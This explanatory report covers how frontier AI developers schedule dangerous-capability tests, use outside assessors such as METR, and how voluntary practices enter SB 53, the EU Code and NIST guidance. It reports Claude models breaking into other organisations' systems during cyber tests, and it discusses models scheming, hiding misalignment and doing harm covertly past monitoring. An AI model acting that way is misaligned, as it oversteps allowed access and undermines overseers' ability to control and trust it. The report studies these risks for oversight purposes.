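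Some developers start a limited deployment while testing continues. The Frontier Model Forum's examples include early access for trusted partners and low limits on how many requests each user can send. A developer may also install safeguards strong enough for the worst result it considers possible, then do the detailed assessment during the limited deployment. For example, Heron's developer could add the filters it would need if Heron turned out to help novices make weapons, then complete the bottleneck assessment while a few hundred customers use the product.

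This saves time, but the detailed results arrive after people have started using the model, so the approach is only as safe as the safeguards and the limits on access. The Forum also notes that being able to reverse a deployment helps mainly with risks that grow gradually. If more and more users tried to commit fraud with Heron, the developer would have time to restrict it, but restricting it after one successful attack on a power grid would be too late. For models with large jumps in ability, the Forum says developers may limit access to essential teams until safeguards and monitoring are in place.

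### How the members' rules have changed

Three members once used numerical rules to decide when to test, based on "effective compute", a measure that treats better training methods as additional computation. In its December 2023 framework, OpenAI called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Anthropic set the threshold at a fourfold increase in its first policy, from September 2023, and Google DeepMind aimed in its May 2024 framework to test at every sixfold increase.

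Those numbers could considerably change how many times a model is tested. Suppose a model finishes training with just over 16 times the effective compute of the last one its developer tested. OpenAI's rule would have required tests at about two, four, eight and 16 times the earlier level. Anthropic's would have required two tests, and Google DeepMind's one.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind also limited the time between tests, because better prompting and fine-tuning can improve a model after its main training. Both set the limit at three months of progress in these techniques. In October 2024 Anthropic extended its limit to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality elicitation. Frequent testing can therefore make each test worse when the same small team must do them all.

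Companies revise their frameworks often. Anthropic put three versions of its policy into effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. The table therefore gives the date of the version it describes.

| Developer | Version | What calls for testing or a new assessment | Earlier numerical rule (no longer in force) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | February 2025 | Training and deployment of a new frontier model; a major update that could meaningfully increase a deployed model's abilities | None |
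| Anthropic | February 2026 (3.0) | A Risk Report every three to six months | Four times the effective compute, or three months of better elicitation (six months from October 2024) |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | "Regular" tests of the most powerful models; signs of an exceptional increase in ability | Six times the effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning progress |
| Meta | February 2025 | Indicators during development that suggest a need for further tests | None |
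| Microsoft | February 2025 | Early indicators during and after pre-training and before deployment, then at least every six months | None |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | External release of a frontier model; a much more capable agent, even if only staff use it; a significant change in deployment; an unexpectedly large gain from an update | Twice the effective compute |

The three companies replaced their computation rules in different ways. OpenAI now lists the kinds of deployment its framework covers, including internal agents and significant new features. Google DeepMind still calls for regular testing but no longer gives a number. Anthropic moved to a calendar schedule, although it applies to reports rather than tests.

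According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI, the reports cover all of Anthropic's public models. They also cover internal models that the company determines could pose significant risks beyond those of the public ones, so Anthropic has to assess an internal model somehow before deciding whether to report on it.

Besides its reporting schedule, Anthropic has a review process before internal deployment that also guards against missing an internal model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on this process. The report came about four months after the April risk report on Mythos Preview, within the range set by version 3.0 of the company's scaling policy. By then, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4, and the August report lists the coverage dates of risk reports among the recent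 changes to the policy.

A reporting interval is different from a testing interval. A company that publishes a report every six months could rely on tests from the month before or from the previous year, so readers need the date of each test and the model version it covered.

The newer rules are more sensible than the old ones in that they can account for new tools, internal agents and changes in how people use a model, but they are harder to check. An auditor with access to training records could have worked out roughly when effective compute had doubled, although developers had to estimate how much their better methods added to it. It is much harder to prove that a company should have considered an update "significant" or an increase "exceptional". Microsoft's framework partly avoids this problem by combining event triggers with a maximum of six months between tests, so a series of updates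 that each seem minor can't postpone testing indefinitely.

### Reporting intervals in the EU and California

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, similarly bases the timing of tests on both events and the calendar. Companies that sign the code must carry out a full risk assessment before putting a covered model on the market. Between full assessments, they must run lighter tests at trigger points they define themselves. The code suggests basing these on time, training computation, development stage, who has access to the model, the computation available when it runs, or the tools it can use.

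Signatories must also update their report to the EU's AI Office if they have reason to think it no longer justifies the model's release. For their most capable models on the market, they must send an updated report at least every six months. They can skip this update in a few cases, such as when the model hasn't changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets a shorter interval for a narrower subject. Every three months, large frontier developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They can choose another reasonable schedule if they tell the office in writing. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, and review their safety frameworks at least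 once a year.

Neither document requires a full set of dangerous capability tests every three or six months. California's quarterly rule sets when companies must send summaries but doesn't specify how often they must carry out the assessments. The EU's six-monthly update is closer to a testing requirement because the company has to explain why the model's risks are still acceptable, which is hard to do with old evidence if the model has changed.

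The California rule covers a case like Anthropic's Model 2, which staff used before any public release. The EU's six-monthly update requirement applies to models on the market, so it wouldn't cover such a case.

### How long testers have had

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models. Testers of GPT-4 had six months before its release in 2023, and one of them told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

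The comparison doesn't prove that OpenAI's later tests were worse. By 2025, companies had automated much of the work and could reuse tests they had written for earlier models. But automation speeds up running tests more than it speeds up the search for unforeseen dangers, and expert red teams do most of that work.

Automation can do little to shorten an evaluation. METR's time-horizon evaluations, for example, take a week or more, although the runs take only about a day. Staff have to arrange secure access to an unreleased model and learn how it behaves before they can start, and they also have to repair tasks and review runs. METR may publish the result much later. Its list of recent models without a published time horizon included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

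METR had far longer for its 2026 assessment of Anthropic, about 11 weeks between August and October according to Wu. It used internal data to measure how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, so the project's length isn't directly comparable to that of a pre-release test. Still, the length suggests that work this deep is better scheduled separately from releases. An 11-week assessment would delay most releases, but a developer could commission one every year and run quicker tests on each new model in between.

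Likewise, the Forum has suggested running threat simulations periodically and applying the results to similar models. But a model released soon after the deep assessment may not resemble the models it covered. The developer then has to decide whether the quick tests show enough similarity, which is a relative capability assessment and has the usual problems of that method.

### How much can change between two tests

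If an ability doubles every d months, then after t months it has grown by a factor of:

growth = 2^(t ÷ d)

An ability that doubles every eight months grows about 1.7-fold between tests held six months apart, while one that doubles every four months grows about 2.8-fold.

| Doubling time | Growth over three months | Growth over six months |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.3-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 7 months | 1.3-fold | 1.8-fold |
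| 4 months | 1.7-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 3.5 months | 1.8-fold | 3.3-fold |

If a developer's models start improving twice as fast, the developer has to test twice as often to keep the amount of improvement between tests the same. A testing interval that was reasonable when the developer wrote its framework can therefore become too long.

METR (2026) found that the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that the pace may since have doubled, though relative to a different baseline period. As a rough illustration, if the doubling time fell from seven months to 3.5, the time horizon would grow 3.3-fold in six months instead of 1.8-fold.

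If the ability of the newest models doubles every four months, it would rise by about 55% during an 11-week assessment.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems more reliable than the time horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But including people's failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR assigned better people to the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

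### Why growth on a scale is not growth in risk

Equal multiples of a model's time horizon aren't equally hard to achieve, which is one reason a 2.8-fold increase doesn't make a model 2.8 times as dangerous. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human working time. He found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Raising a time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

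The scale also covers a limited range of work, because METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and computer security, and each has clear instructions and an automatic check for success. METR found similar exponential growth in other subjects, but at different levels, and agents did worse on messier tasks. Rapid progress on these tasks is more relevant to cyberattacks than to laboratory work with viruses, though even a cyberattack may involve human defenders and incomplete information.

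Risk can also change in steps when ability grows smoothly. Suppose the easiest attack that would cause serious harm takes a skilled person ten hours. If Heron's horizon grows from one hour to two, that makes little difference to the attack, but growth from eight hours to 16 could make it practical. A further doubling to 32 hours might add little if Heron could already do the work. The harm also depends on how many people attempt the attack and whether Heron's safeguards stop them.

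A growth rate is still useful for deciding when to test next if the developer also considers how far the model is from a threshold. If Heron's horizon is two hours and the threshold is ten, its successors have to improve fivefold, or by about 2.3 doublings. At four months per doubling, that takes a little over nine months. But if the measured horizon is too low by a factor of 2.3, the true figure is 4.6 hours, and the threshold is about four and a half months away. A developer that scheduled its next test for nine months later could be testing more than four months after the threshold was crossed, even with the right growth rate.

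This calculation has become difficult for the leading models. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were also becoming harder to measure. A developer that can't tell how far a model is from a threshold can't use the growth rate to justify a long wait between tests, so a short maximum interval and tests before internal use become more important.

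## What outside assessors are asked to do

A developer chooses the adversary, the budget and the schedule for its own tests, so outsiders may want someone else to check the results. The Frontier Model Forum's technical report *Third-Party Assessments* (August 2025) describes how members use outside organisations for this. It names three functions: confirmation, which checks the developer's own work; robustness, which tests its safety claims by different methods; and supplementation, which adds expertise or staff it lacks.

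### What each function involves

Confirmation can take three forms. In replication testing, the assessor reruns the developer's tests, usually only those whose results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. In a methodology review, the assessor examines whether the tests measure what they should, without running any. For example, the assessor might ask whether a hacking contest measures the ability to attack real systems or just puzzle-solving. In a holistic review, the assessor checks the whole argument, from the test results to the conclusion that the model is safe, for weak inferences and unstated assumptions.

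When the goal is robustness, assessors use their own methods. Some choose what to test and how, which the Forum calls open-ended assessment. The Forum's examples are METR, which has its own tasks for measuring how well AI agents do research, and Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme. Other assessors do adversarial testing, the Forum's term for red-teaming the safeguards.

In supplementation, outside assessors do part of the developer's internal assessment. A biosecurity specialist might help write a threat model, or an outside team might run tests during a busy period.

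### One biology claim, checked in each way

Suppose Heron's developer claims that Heron Lite stays below the biology threshold. Lite got 31% on 300 questions about failed virology experiments, while specialists averaged 40%. The developer concludes that Lite can't make up for a novice's lack of laboratory skills. The table shows some mistakes that each kind of work might reveal.

| Work | What the assessor might find | What the assessor could still miss |
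|---|---|---|
| Replication | The software cut off some correct answers | The questions test the wrong skill |
| Methodology review | The questions have no photographs, though diagnosing a failed cell culture often requires looking at it | A fault in the software |
| Holistic review | The developer assumed that an attacker would use only Lite | A weakness that the documents don't mention |
| Open-ended assessment | With web search and better instructions, Lite outperforms the specialists | Dangers outside the assessor's own methods |
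| Adversarial testing | Lite had refused questions that it could answer | A jailbreak that nobody on the team thought of |
| Supplementation | Novices usually fail at a step that the developer hadn't planned to test | A wrong conclusion that the developer later draws from the improved test |

Even a small software fault could change the conclusion. If the software had cut off 21 correct answers, Lite's real score would be 38%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 32.5% to 43.5%. That range includes the specialists' average, so the developer could no longer say that Lite scores lower than the specialists. The assessor would probably find the fault only by rebuilding the test from its documentation, because rerunning the developer's software would cut off answers in the same way.

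The Frontier Model Forum suggests that confirmation may be enough for models far from a threshold, while models near or above one might also benefit from robustness work. This is a sensible way to use scarce experts, but it depends on knowing how far the model is from the threshold. In Lite's case, the developer estimates that distance from its own test, and the score may be too low because of poor elicitation. If it is, the developer would wrongly conclude that it didn't need the open-ended assessment most likely to reveal the error.

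### Whether supplementation is independent

The Forum counts supplementation as third-party assessment, although it says the work is "less about evaluating claims" than about designing tests or adding capacity. It also lists independence of judgement among the features that effective assessments generally share, whatever their function. But a virologist who helps design Lite's test has no say in how the developer interprets the result, however good her judgement is.

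Supplementation can greatly improve a test, and a developer without virologists may need that help more than it needs a reviewer. But supplementation shouldn't count as an independent check on the developer's claim. If a company reports that "third parties contributed to our biology assessment", readers need to know whether they examined the conclusion or only helped produce the evidence.

The Forum says that open-ended assessment of robustness can also involve the developer's own employees, if they are sufficiently independent of the team that ran the original tests. These employees might well find mistakes, but they aren't a third party in the ordinary sense.

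Outside help can also introduce errors. Anthropic reports that the same evaluation partner built the tests in all four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during testing. The partner was supplementing Anthropic's work, and someone still had to check its tests.

Conflicts can also arise when an organisation that writes evaluation questions also serves as an outside evaluator. SecureBio wrote virology questions that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all use, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names it as one of the company's evaluators. SecureBio is well placed to judge whether a developer ran the questions properly, but less well placed to judge whether they are the right questions, because it would be reviewing its own work.

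### Verification, validation, audit and accreditation

Other industries already have terms for outside checks. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that these may correspond to parts of its scheme, but it left the comparison to a later publication. The only technical report it had added by September 2026 concerns cyber risks, so the mapping had not appeared in that series. A rough version might look like this:

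| Established term | Usual meaning | Closest part of the Forum's scheme | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking that something meets a stated requirement | Replication testing | A score can be correct even if no one has defined the requirement precisely |
| Validation | Checking that something suits its intended use | Methodology review | The review covers the test, not the model |
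| Audit | An independent, documented examination against agreed criteria | Holistic review | Developers have no common criteria |
| Accreditation | Formal recognition that an assessor is competent | None | It concerns the assessor, and the Forum leaves it to future work |

Robustness work has no close equivalent in the table. An assessor who invents a test for Lite might disprove the developer's claim, but isn't checking Lite against a requirement written beforehand.

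The Forum's report excludes wider auditing practices and checks of legal compliance. That is reasonable for a description of current practice, but companies and governments increasingly talk about audits. Six companies, for instance, have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. Anyone familiar with financial audits will expect an auditor to apply rules that the company didn't write.

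Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks much of this talk is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. No settled method exists for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control, and a model may have learned to do well on the tests companies use. She would rather have outsiders investigate open questions, as scientists do, and publish what they find.

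Her argument is strong for conclusions about risk but weaker for procedures. An auditor could already check whether Microsoft tested a model within the six months its framework allows, or whether a report names the version the developer tested. Those checks would show whether the company kept its promises, though not whether the model is safe. Much of what auditors do elsewhere is this kind of checking.

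### How much an assessor should see

The Frontier Model Forum recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and protecting secrets such as training data and model weights. Access should vary with the work. Someone replicating a test needs a nearly identical version of the model and the original instructions, while someone doing a holistic review may need only documents. The Forum also expects assessors to sign confidentiality agreements and show that they can keep material secure before they receive it.

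This caution is reasonable because an assessor with a version of Heron that answers every question about pathogens is another target for thieves, and a small non-profit may have weaker security than the developer. The problem is that the developer usually decides what is necessary. It also decides whether to involve outsiders at all, since the Forum recommends their work "where appropriate" and describes it as a complement to internal processes.

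A developer can also leave something out by accident. When Anthropic first looked for cases in which Claude had reached the internet during cyber tests, it searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's staff noticed the omission only in August 2026, because they had to assemble records for METR. METR wouldn't have seen the fourth incident if it had received only the records that Anthropic's search identified as relevant.

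METR asks for much more than the Forum's minimum. Its recommendations for assessing the risk of losing control of AI cover three subjects:

- Alignment: what the developer's internal incidents reveal, and whether training may be hiding evidence of worse problems.
- Control: whether AI agents inside the company could do serious harm without anyone catching them.
- Research: how much AI is speeding up the company's own progress.

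The evidence needed to answer these questions is in incident records, monitoring systems and internal research data, so an outsider can't answer them by testing the finished product. The questions also concern the company as a whole. For misalignment risk, METR (2026) considers periodic assessments of a company much more promising than the usual assessment of one model at its public release.

METR tried this approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risks from agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, four of the Forum's six members. In a later progress report, METR said that its broad analysis and deep access let it state the limits of the risk without the caveats of earlier projects. METR was judging its own work, but a reviewer who has seen internal records does have to take less on trust.

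Anthropic, a Forum member, has since gone well beyond the minimum. On 15 October 2026, it announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It says it wants to help evaluators understand a company's systems as well as the company does. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In the same article, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, says that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Repeatability is a particular problem here because other researchers cannot check a finding that depends on records only six outsiders have seen.

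### METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's review of 20 October, a holistic review in the Forum's terms, came out after that announcement, but METR had agreed to it earlier and on less generous terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on the internal version of Anthropic's August report and called their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing. The reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments and kept all their conclusions.

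The October 2026 review used fewer kinds of evidence than METR had used a year earlier, although the models had become much more capable. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided drafts and other internal material, answered written questions and let METR interview staff.

The part of Anthropic's August report that METR reviewed makes eight main claims about models that might act against their developer's intentions. They include three broad reasons for thinking that the risk is low:

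1. The models are unlikely to be very good at doing harm covertly.
2. Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that Anthropic doesn't know about, is "very unlikely".
3. If a model did try to cause a catastrophe, safeguards would probably stop it. For the hidden, pervasive kind of misalignment, Anthropic calls this only "somewhat likely".

Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. This is closest to the first of Anthropic's reasons. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

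This kind of agreement may not last long. If a model is safe because it isn't good enough at covert harm, each more capable successor needs a new assessment, whereas good training and close monitoring by the developer may keep a somewhat more capable successor safe too. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its argument that models may have stronger covert abilities than it believes, and that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

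Jurkovic and colleagues also weren't confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk, so their agreement with the developer should provide only limited reassurance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a review would agree with the developer 90% of the time when the risk is low and 60% of the time when it is high. Someone who initially thought there was a 10% chance of high risk should lower that estimate only to about 7% after learning that the reviewers agreed (0.1 × 0.6 ÷ (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 0.069).

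In its March 2026 review of the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, METR agreed with Anthropic on limited evidence, relying partly on the model's weeks of use without a major incident (METR, 2026). Such evidence is useful but unavailable before a model's release. Two months later, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the risks of automated AI research but found the evidence in the company's report inadequate. METR then updated its review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report. An outside review can therefore improve a developer's argument even when it doesn't change the conclusion.

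### What METR could publish in November

METR had deeper access for the next review. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, drew on a private version of the same August report and extensive other internal data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low for the models Anthropic had by 15 July, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research. This disagreement is more specific than a judgement that the evidence is thin, and readers can compare it with a threshold Anthropic had set for itself.

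In the wider assessment published that day, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, which left readers with less evidence for judging METR's conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that there were redactions and say whether its findings depended on them. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The loss is more serious because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and an outside expert might have read it differently.

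*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto the embedded team's conclusions but can require redactions of some sensitive findings. The team may therefore not be able to publish all the evidence for its conclusions.

Cotra had argued in September for publishing as much of the underlying evidence as possible. Competitors could then copy methods that work, scientists outside the industry could form their own views, and anyone could see whether an evaluator had been too friendly. She accepts that trade secrets will prevent full disclosure. When METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, for example, it explained its methods but did not publish its prompts and code.

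The Forum proposed in its brief on biology reporting that trusted networks should see details that the public can't. Similarly, a second qualified group could examine the redacted evidence and publish whether it agreed with METR. Readers would still have to trust someone, but they would no longer depend on one organisation's interpretation.

### What makes an assessor independent

Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR largely meets the financial part of this test. It accepts no payment for its risk assessments and evaluations, and it can't take donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. But METR acknowledges on its funding page that it uses significant amounts of free computation from AI companies, in the form of tokens. It also has a small contract with the European AI Office.

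Social ties, as well as money, may influence assessors. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no. The post quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. An accountant with close personal ties to a client would generally have to withdraw from the audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people for the job, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

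The conflict raised in the first objection is real, though METR's reviews are some evidence against a strong bias. An evaluator that wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to call the company's report far from adequate or suggest that its models had crossed a threshold. But METR's work involves many close questions, and people with friends at a company may still give it the benefit of the doubt on those. Excluding everyone with ties to the industry would also leave very few assessors for now. The Frontier Model Forum notes that few organisations can do this work and that few people know both AI and a field such as biosecurity.

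The objection about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges wrote a month before the new arrangement began, but the comparison is still weak because a bank can't dismiss its supervisors, while METR's access depends on the developer's consent. Of the 15 model evaluation reports that METR lists, 12 were done in partnership with developers, and the other three cover DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR could still test its public products, but it would lose the incident records and research data it needs to answer its three questions.

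## How voluntary practice enters standards and law

METR can examine Anthropic's records only because Anthropic lets it, and no company has to follow a Forum brief. But some practices that began as voluntary are now part of government guidance and legislation, where ignoring them can have consequences.

### Practice, recommendation, standard and duty

| | Who decides | Whom it binds | What follows a breach |
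|---|---|---|---|
| Common practice | Each developer for itself | No one | Nothing formal |
| Recommended practice | A body such as the Forum or NIST | No one, unless a company commits to it | Criticism, at most |
| Consensus standard | A recognised standards body, through a formal procedure | Companies that adopt it, or that must meet it under a contract or law | Loss of a certificate or contract, for example |
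| Legal duty | A legislature or regulator | Everyone the law covers | A fine, an order or a lawsuit |

Publishing a safety framework went from voluntary practice to legal duty in about two years. METR and Anthropic published versions in September 2023, and other developers followed. The Forum recommended what a framework should contain in November 2024. In September 2025, California passed a law requiring large developers to publish one, without waiting for a standards body to act.

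Public promises, such as the Seoul commitments, are stronger than recommendations but weaker than legal duties. Each company that makes one is named as having agreed to it, but usually risks only its reputation by breaking it.

### A Forum term and a government term

The Forum's vocabulary seems to have entered law along with the practice, although the evidence is circumstantial. Titles on the Forum's publications list refer to "safety frameworks" until April 2025 and to "frontier AI frameworks" from June. A California Assembly analysis of an earlier version of SB 53 called the companies' documents "safety protocols", but the law the governor signed on 29 September 2025 calls them "frontier AI frameworks".

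The timing fits borrowing but doesn't prove it, and the law doesn't mention the Forum. Lawmakers more clearly copied the practice. They wrote in the findings of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) that major developers had already established such frameworks "as an industry best practice", but that not all developers reported consistently or sufficiently.

The contents overlap too. In its brief, the Forum calls for thresholds, assessments, mitigations and internal governance, and all four are among the ten subjects that California requires a framework to cover. The law adds others, including the security of unreleased model weights and risks from internal use. But it omits the most demanding part of the Forum's version, a commitment to restrict development or deployment if a model crosses a threshold without effective safeguards. In California, a company must describe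 in its framework how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model, but it doesn't have to say that it would ever decide against deployment.

The Forum has also taken terms from government, including a definition of "red teaming." In July 2023, companies promised in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) to establish or join a forum for developing shared standards and best practices, and the document named red teaming as a subject for future standards. Four of the companies then announced the Frontier Model Forum, according to Akin's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments*. The Forum published its first brief, on red teaming, that October, days before President Biden's executive order on AI gave the definition that the Forum later borrowed.

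President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That ended its requirement for developers to report red-team results to the government, but the definition is still in the Forum's taxonomy.

### What California's law makes of industry practice

SB 53's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Each must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The law doesn't define "industry-consensus best practices" or specify how many companies must agree and whether their agreement must be in writing.

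A Forum brief could serve as evidence of such a consensus, but a court or the state's attorney general could reasonably treat it as evidence only of what the Forum's members agree on, not the whole industry. Although specialists from six major developers contributed to the brief, the Forum calls its conclusions preliminary, and in April 2025 half of the developers with published frameworks were not members.

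The law requires a company to describe its approach to best practices, but not to adopt any particular practice. Whether a company follows a brief therefore doesn't by itself determine whether it complies with the law.

A voluntary practice becomes legally enforceable if a large developer writes it into its own framework, because the law requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Suppose Heron's developer promises in its framework to follow the Forum's advice and publish an example task from each biology evaluation. If it then publishes a report without one, it has broken the framework and may owe a penalty. A competitor that never made the promise could lawfully leave out the example.

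This gives a cautious company a reason to promise little. The company can also weaken its framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. But unlike the Forum, California can enforce a specific promise once a company has made it.

The law requires less outside checking than an earlier version of the bill. According to the Assembly analysis, that version would have required annual third-party audits, starting in 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The final text instead requires developers to describe how they use third parties and summarise how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing each new model.

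Voluntary guidance can also become binding through California's rules on reporting serious incidents. The state's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to those rules if its requirements are at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chooses the alternative can satisfy the state's rules by meeting it, but violates state law if it doesn't. The Forum's briefs can't be designated because they aren't federal documents. But if a federal agency put the advice from the Forum's May 2026 brief on incident reporting into suitable guidance, California could make it enforceable against developers that opted in.

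### What counts as adequate testing in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and signing the Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's requirements by other means.

The Code describes a good evaluation in more detail than California does. It calls for evaluations that are at least state of the art and rigorous enough that their results hold outside the test and others can reproduce them. Elicitation must be strong enough to match what realistic attackers could do, and evaluators need adequate expertise, time and access to the model.

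The rule on elicitation closely resembles the Forum's advice from April 2025. A signatory could therefore cite the Forum's report to show that its method is recognised. It would still have to show that it had applied the method well to the model in question and that the method was still up to date. Under the Code, the state of the art is a more demanding standard than best practice, so evidence of what most developers do may not be enough. The report also becomes weaker evidence as techniques improve.

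An earlier draft, the second, would also have used industry agreement to help make companies' risk levels comparable. It asked companies to define these levels, where possible, "on a fixed and comparable scale across Signatories", partly by aligning with best practice (quoted in Pistillo, 2025, *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*). Pistillo, of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argued that companies' thresholds were too loose and too different for outsiders to compare.

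His remedy was a shared list of "precursory capabilities", the component abilities that a model needs before it can do something more dangerous. He wanted standards bodies to write the list because they involve governments and academics as well as companies, but suggested that the Forum could first build a preliminary consensus among developers. This division of work is sensible because the Forum can gather specialists quickly, while a standards body can give people outside the companies a say in the result.

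### The Forum's advice to NIST

NIST cannot make most companies follow its guidance, but its documents can influence formal standards and laws. The Forum has commented on two NIST projects, guidance on the misuse of AI models and a standard for testing AI.

NIST published the first draft of the misuse guidance, numbered AI 800-1, in July 2024. In the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comment on NIST Dual Use Report 800-1* (2024), sent that September, the Forum made four main requests:

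- The guidance should state whether its comparison with an attacker's other resources amounts to a "marginal risk" approach.
- It should specify what kinds of outside expert developers should consult, such as virologists with laboratory experience.
- It should put more emphasis on the dangers of publishing too much about evaluations.
- It should distinguish AI models from the systems around them.

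All four echoed themes from the Forum's brief on best practices, published six weeks earlier. But the term "marginal risk" also had a source outside the Forum. To support its request, the Forum quoted a definition from a report by another US government agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration.

The request about publication shows how industry advice can make a rule less demanding. NIST's draft asked developers to document their evaluations in enough detail for others to reproduce them. The Forum responded by proposing the compromise from its brief, sharing some test questions and hiding the rest. That is a reasonable answer to a real danger, but it would also reduce the scrutiny companies face.

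Other industry groups took different positions. The AI Alliance asked NIST to build on the Forum's best practices and other existing frameworks. SIIA, a trade association for software companies, wanted NIST to label practices "aspirational" where technical guidance was lacking.

NIST released a second public draft in January 2025 that, like the first, imposed no duties. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed more guidance for companies elsewhere in the AI supply chain and more detail on timelines.

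California's SB 53 uses the idea of marginal risk without naming it. Under the law, information from a frontier model doesn't count towards catastrophic risk if it is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for a general-purpose AI model. The exclusion applies if Heron repeats instructions from a library book, but not if the only other source is the rival model Kestrel. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks, by contrast, counts public AI models among an attacker's existing tools. Because the law leaves such models out of its baseline, one developer's dangerous release can't be used to justify the next, which makes the baseline less prone to "risk creep".

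The second project is a standard on testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). It is part of a pilot in which NIST writes a "zero draft" with public input and then submits it to a standards body. In 2025, NIST published an outline of a framework for designing tests for many kinds of AI and invited comments by 12 September.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) argued that the most capable models need separate guidance. It contrasted them with a program that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays. The program may make mistakes, but its inputs, outputs and risks are well understood, so it is fairly easy to specify what to test. This is harder for a frontier model because nobody can list in advance everything it might do. The Forum proposed an appendix that would draw on its own technical reports, including the three types of capability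 assessment and the three functions of outside assessors. It wanted NIST to contribute the result to the work of ISO and IEC, the main international standards organisations in this field.

The Forum also asked NIST to separate tests that help a company develop a product from tests that check whether the product meets a standard. Both kinds of test may use the same methods, but they need different rules. A red team looking for unknown weaknesses in Heron should be free to change its plan, but an assessor who must pass or fail Heron needs criteria fixed beforehand.

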